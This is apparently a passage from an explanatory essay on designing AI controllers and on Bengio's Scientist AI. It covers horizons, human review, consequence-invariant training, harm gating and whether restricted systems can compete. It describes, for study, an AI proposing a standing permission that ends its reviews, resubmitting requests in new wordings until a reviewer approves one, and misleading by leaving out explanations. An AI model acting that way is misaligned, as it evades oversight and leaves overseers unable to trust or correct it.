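If the controller has to return its hardware after each question, a long horizon no longer gives it a reason to pay 1, because the hardware is worth at most 0.16 on the original kind of question, however many questions follow. If the controller can rent the hardware for 0.1 per question, it still gets 8.6 over ten questions, the same as it would by buying. The owner can also refuse to lend the hardware again.

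A controller that returns the machine can still benefit from it later if it keeps the results. Suppose the controller already knows its next ten questions. It can pay 1 for one session, answer them all and store the answers, for the same net gain of 0.6 as buying the machine. Trained models, saved programs and prepaid accounts can also carry the benefit forward. A designer who doesn't want compute to persist has to clear these too, or reveal the questions one at a time.

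### Whether later decisions count

Shortening the horizon to one decision has a similar effect on purchases and removes the reason to store answers for later. But the controller still takes free compute that helps with the current question, regardless of the effect on other users. A surcharge of 0.2 would prevent this on the original questions, but not on those where a computation succeeds only one time in four, because the hardware is worth 0.32 there.

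A short horizon can also waste scarce resources. Suppose a perfect source is free but will answer only once, and the controller can compute the answer to today's question but not tomorrow's. If it saves the source for tomorrow, it gets 0.8 today and 1 tomorrow, for a total of 1.8. A controller that considers only today's question uses the source immediately and gets 1 today and 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.5.

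Leaving later benefits out of the controller's objective weakens its incentive to accumulate compute, but the designer should still count later harms so that the controller has an incentive to avoid them. If an experiment will interrupt a service next week, the designer should apply the penalty for that interruption when the controller runs the experiment. The designer also has to train the controller on the same horizon, or training may select for a longer one.

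### Whether the controller acts or only proposes

A controller that only proposes actions leaves the decision to a person who may know about effects that its objective omits. How much this helps depends on what that person can see.

Suppose half of the experiments that a controller proposes cost 0.3 in all, and the other half do additional harm worth 0.3. Compared with computing at most twice, running one of the harmless experiments gains 0.145 and running one of the harmful ones loses 0.155. The controller's case for each is identical, because its objective omits the harm. A review takes time worth 0.02, and the reviewer approves every harmless proposal:

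| Policy | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|
| Forbid all experiments | 0 |
| Allow all experiments without review | −0.005 |
| Reviewer sees only the controller's case | −0.025 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of harmful proposals | 0.037 |
| Reviewer catches all harmful proposals | 0.053 |

A reviewer who sees only the controller's case for each proposal approves everything, which is worse than having no reviewer. To do better than a ban, the reviewer has to catch about a third of the harmful proposals. That requires evidence that doesn't come from the controller, such as a list of who uses the service.

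Resubmission weakens review further. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time and judges each new wording independently, a request submitted in ten wordings has a 65% chance of being approved at least once. The designer should therefore limit resubmissions and show the reviewer earlier refusals.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how human review becomes less reliable. A summary may omit a plan's main drawback or present the plan attractively, and people check less as they come to trust a system. Review also limits speed. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, speeding up the rest can never make the process more than twice as fast, so operators have more incentive to remove the human as the machine improves.

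The controller can itself propose looser permissions. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a system asked for the best plan within its owner's resources will find that it is one of those resources. At 0.02 per review, reviewing 100 decisions subtracts 2 from the controller's objective, so the plan that scores best may include a standing permission that ends the reviews. A reviewer should treat a request for such a permission as a change to the design, not as a routine proposal.

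### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI uses the restrictive option for nearly all of these choices. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an AI that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals in it. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design.

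Both papers break agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others and to act accordingly.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Removing an AI's intelligence, its goals or its ability to act should greatly reduce the danger. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence and restricts the other two, so that if one restriction fails, the other may still prevent a disaster. It has no memory across queries, and the same query always gets the same answer.

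The system has a generator, which produces hypotheses and chains of reasoning, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to statements. The training data record most text as a claim that somebody made, so the estimator has to infer whether the claim is true. If many web pages said that the Earth is flat, the estimator would learn about the people who write such pages.

Consequence invariance is the main restriction on training. Fornasiere and colleagues require the estimator, and every update to it, to be the same whatever utility function one chooses over the effects of its predictions. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from results in the world. It also rules out rewarding long-run accuracy, because a system could raise its accuracy by making the world more predictable.

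Training a consequence-invariant estimator goes further than limiting the controller's horizon to one decision. A controller with that horizon still made answer A true when doing so cost less than finding out which answer was right. The training compares the estimator's probabilities with fixed data, so it never rewards the estimator for making A true.

Forecasts that influence events remain a problem. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a high forecast starts a run and raises the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator what would happen if it gave each possible answer, though they say getting accurate replies is an open problem. If several forecasts would be accurate, they suggest ignoring the consequences when choosing between them, for example by taking the one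 that commits least about the future. If that means the more uncertain forecast, the rule picks 90%, and the bank probably fails.

A separate check therefore has to consider consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. The odds that the bank fails are 1 to 19 if the system stays silent and 9 to 1 if it publishes its 90% forecast. That is a 171-fold increase, or about 5.1 in natural log-odds, so any threshold below 5.1 blocks the forecast.

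### No experiments

The Scientist AI runs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, two theories fit all past observations equally well, and the system averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to tell them apart.

The controller would report a probability of 0.5 for each answer to a question that no computation can settle, so a user who relied on it would have to guess. In the version where computing might be useless, refusing to experiment loses 0.145 per decision if the experiment is harmless.

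Averaging has an advantage when the theories disagree about harm. Suppose one theory implies that an experiment does unpriced harm worth 0.6 and an equally good theory implies that it does none. A system that arbitrarily settled on the second theory would add nothing to the experiment's price. Averaging the two adds 0.3, which is enough to rule the experiment out.

People can still run experiments for the system. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a separate generator trained to propose experiments that would distinguish between theories. For each candidate experiment, the system samples a theory it considers plausible and simulates the result that theory predicts. It repeats this many times to estimate how much the experiment would reduce uncertainty, and it proposes more informative experiments more often. Humans then decide which experiments to run, and the Scientist AI screens out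 dangerous proposals.

This recovers much of the lost value, but it brings back the problems of human review. Like Lindley's measure, it also ignores how much the answer matters to any decision. Bengio and colleagues (2025) also warn that such a system might plan to tamper with its sources of information. They propose to rule this out by asking the question about a hypothetical world in which the system's computations play no part.

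### Whether the generator is a controller

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the generator "directs attention to relevant features of the world". Choosing what to think about next is a large part of a metareasoning controller's work. Bengio and colleagues (2025) come closer to metareasoning theory by suggesting that the system, while answering a question, search for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about that question. The reduction in uncertainty stands in for the benefit of a computation, and the length of the explanation stands in for the resources the computation uses.

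A controller also decides when to stop. In the design of Bengio and colleagues (2026), ordinary program code that people can inspect calls the components and decides whether to release an answer. The generator and this code together therefore form an inward-facing controller.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator doesn't need to be neutral, because a neutral estimator evaluates whatever it produces. This protects against false statements, but the generator can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose answer A has a 0.9 probability of being correct if an old survey was accurate and 0.1 if it wasn't, and there is an even chance that the survey was accurate. The right estimate for A is 0.5. If the generator proposes only explanations in which the survey was accurate, and the system averages over those, it reports 0.9. A user would then stop and answer A, which is worth 0.5,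 when further computing was worth 0.8.

The estimator can prevent this error by weighting each explanation by its probability and giving the remaining weight to the alternatives. But gating doesn't protect the answer when an important possibility is missing from both the generator's output and the estimator's first estimate.

Gating works better against outward actions. More compute would help the generator find better explanations, but the generator has no action that obtains compute. If a designer connects the generator to tools, the estimator can block each action that it predicts will do harm. As with a spending cap, though, small risks that each fall below the threshold add up over many actions.

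Bengio and colleagues (2026) also offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator. To get harmful outputs past the gate, an estimator would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are rare among randomly initialised networks, and training never rewards them directly. The proof depends on assumptions about how rare these patterns are and how training behaves, and it doesn't cover misuse or errors caused by insufficient data. The paper specifies the method for labelling the training data only as a list of requirements.

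### Where agents begin

In an Alignment Forum comment on the 2025 paper, Raymond D objects that it draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The paper treats a chess program as goal-directed and an ordinary classifier as not. But he argues that a classifier trained to rate chess moves would become a player as soon as somebody called its outputs moves. He also argues that once a system's answers regularly affect the world, it is easy to build an agent out of it by accident, and that if several models of the world fit the data, a very capable system might choose among them without anyone noticing.

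Averaging is meant to remove that last freedom, but a trained network only approximates the average. The chess example is harder to answer because it shows that whether a network is part of an agent can depend on what surrounds it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* likewise predicts that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent.

A defender can reply that training still makes a large difference. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price has been selected for its effects on the world, while an estimator trained on fixed data has not. This suggests a test that doesn't need a sharp line. The designer changes what people will do with an answer, while keeping the facts in the question the same. An honest estimator's answer should stay the same, but an agent's answer should change whenever a different one would now serve its goal.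 (For questions about events that the answer itself influences, the facts don't stay the same, so the test doesn't apply.)

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Raymond D accepts that the proposed measures push systems away from agency and calls the direction promising, but he expects the measures to fail against superhuman capabilities. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he could have communicated the emphasis on non-agents better. He now plans to build an agent from the estimator by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Like any other controller, such an agent would need prices, a horizon and permissions.

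### Whether restricted systems can compete

Gwern argues that systems limited to giving information will lose to agents because agents are better at acting and also become more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. The essay's evidence includes medical trials that stop early once the results are clear, and the Go program AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself. The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a system that cannot act, since the agent can always decline to act.

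The example supports part of this. If the controller had to choose the number of computations in advance, its best choice would be two, worth 0.875 − 0.2 = 0.675. Deciding after each result whether to continue is worth 0.8, a gain of 0.125. That is nearly as large as the 0.145 gained by allowing experiments, and it requires no outward action. Many of Gwern's examples are of this kind, such as networks that choose which parts of an input to examine or how long to process it. A designer can allow these and still forbid the controller to buy hardware or contact people.

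The proof has the same limits as any argument from extra options. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and language models that did worse with a calculator hadn't learned this. The proof also compares systems by the agent's own objective. If that objective omits the harm of interrupting a service, it can favour an experiment even when the interruption makes it worse than no experiment.

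Companies usually see the scores that leave out harm to others. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* notes that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and the interview with Bengio acknowledges the same demand. In such a market, a restricted controller would have a disadvantage of 0.145 per decision. If the operator had to pay for the interruption, through liability or a charge from the service's owner, the restricted controller would instead have an advantage of 0.155. Charging the operator doesn't by itself change the controller's objective, but it gives the operator a reason to add the omitted harm to that objective.
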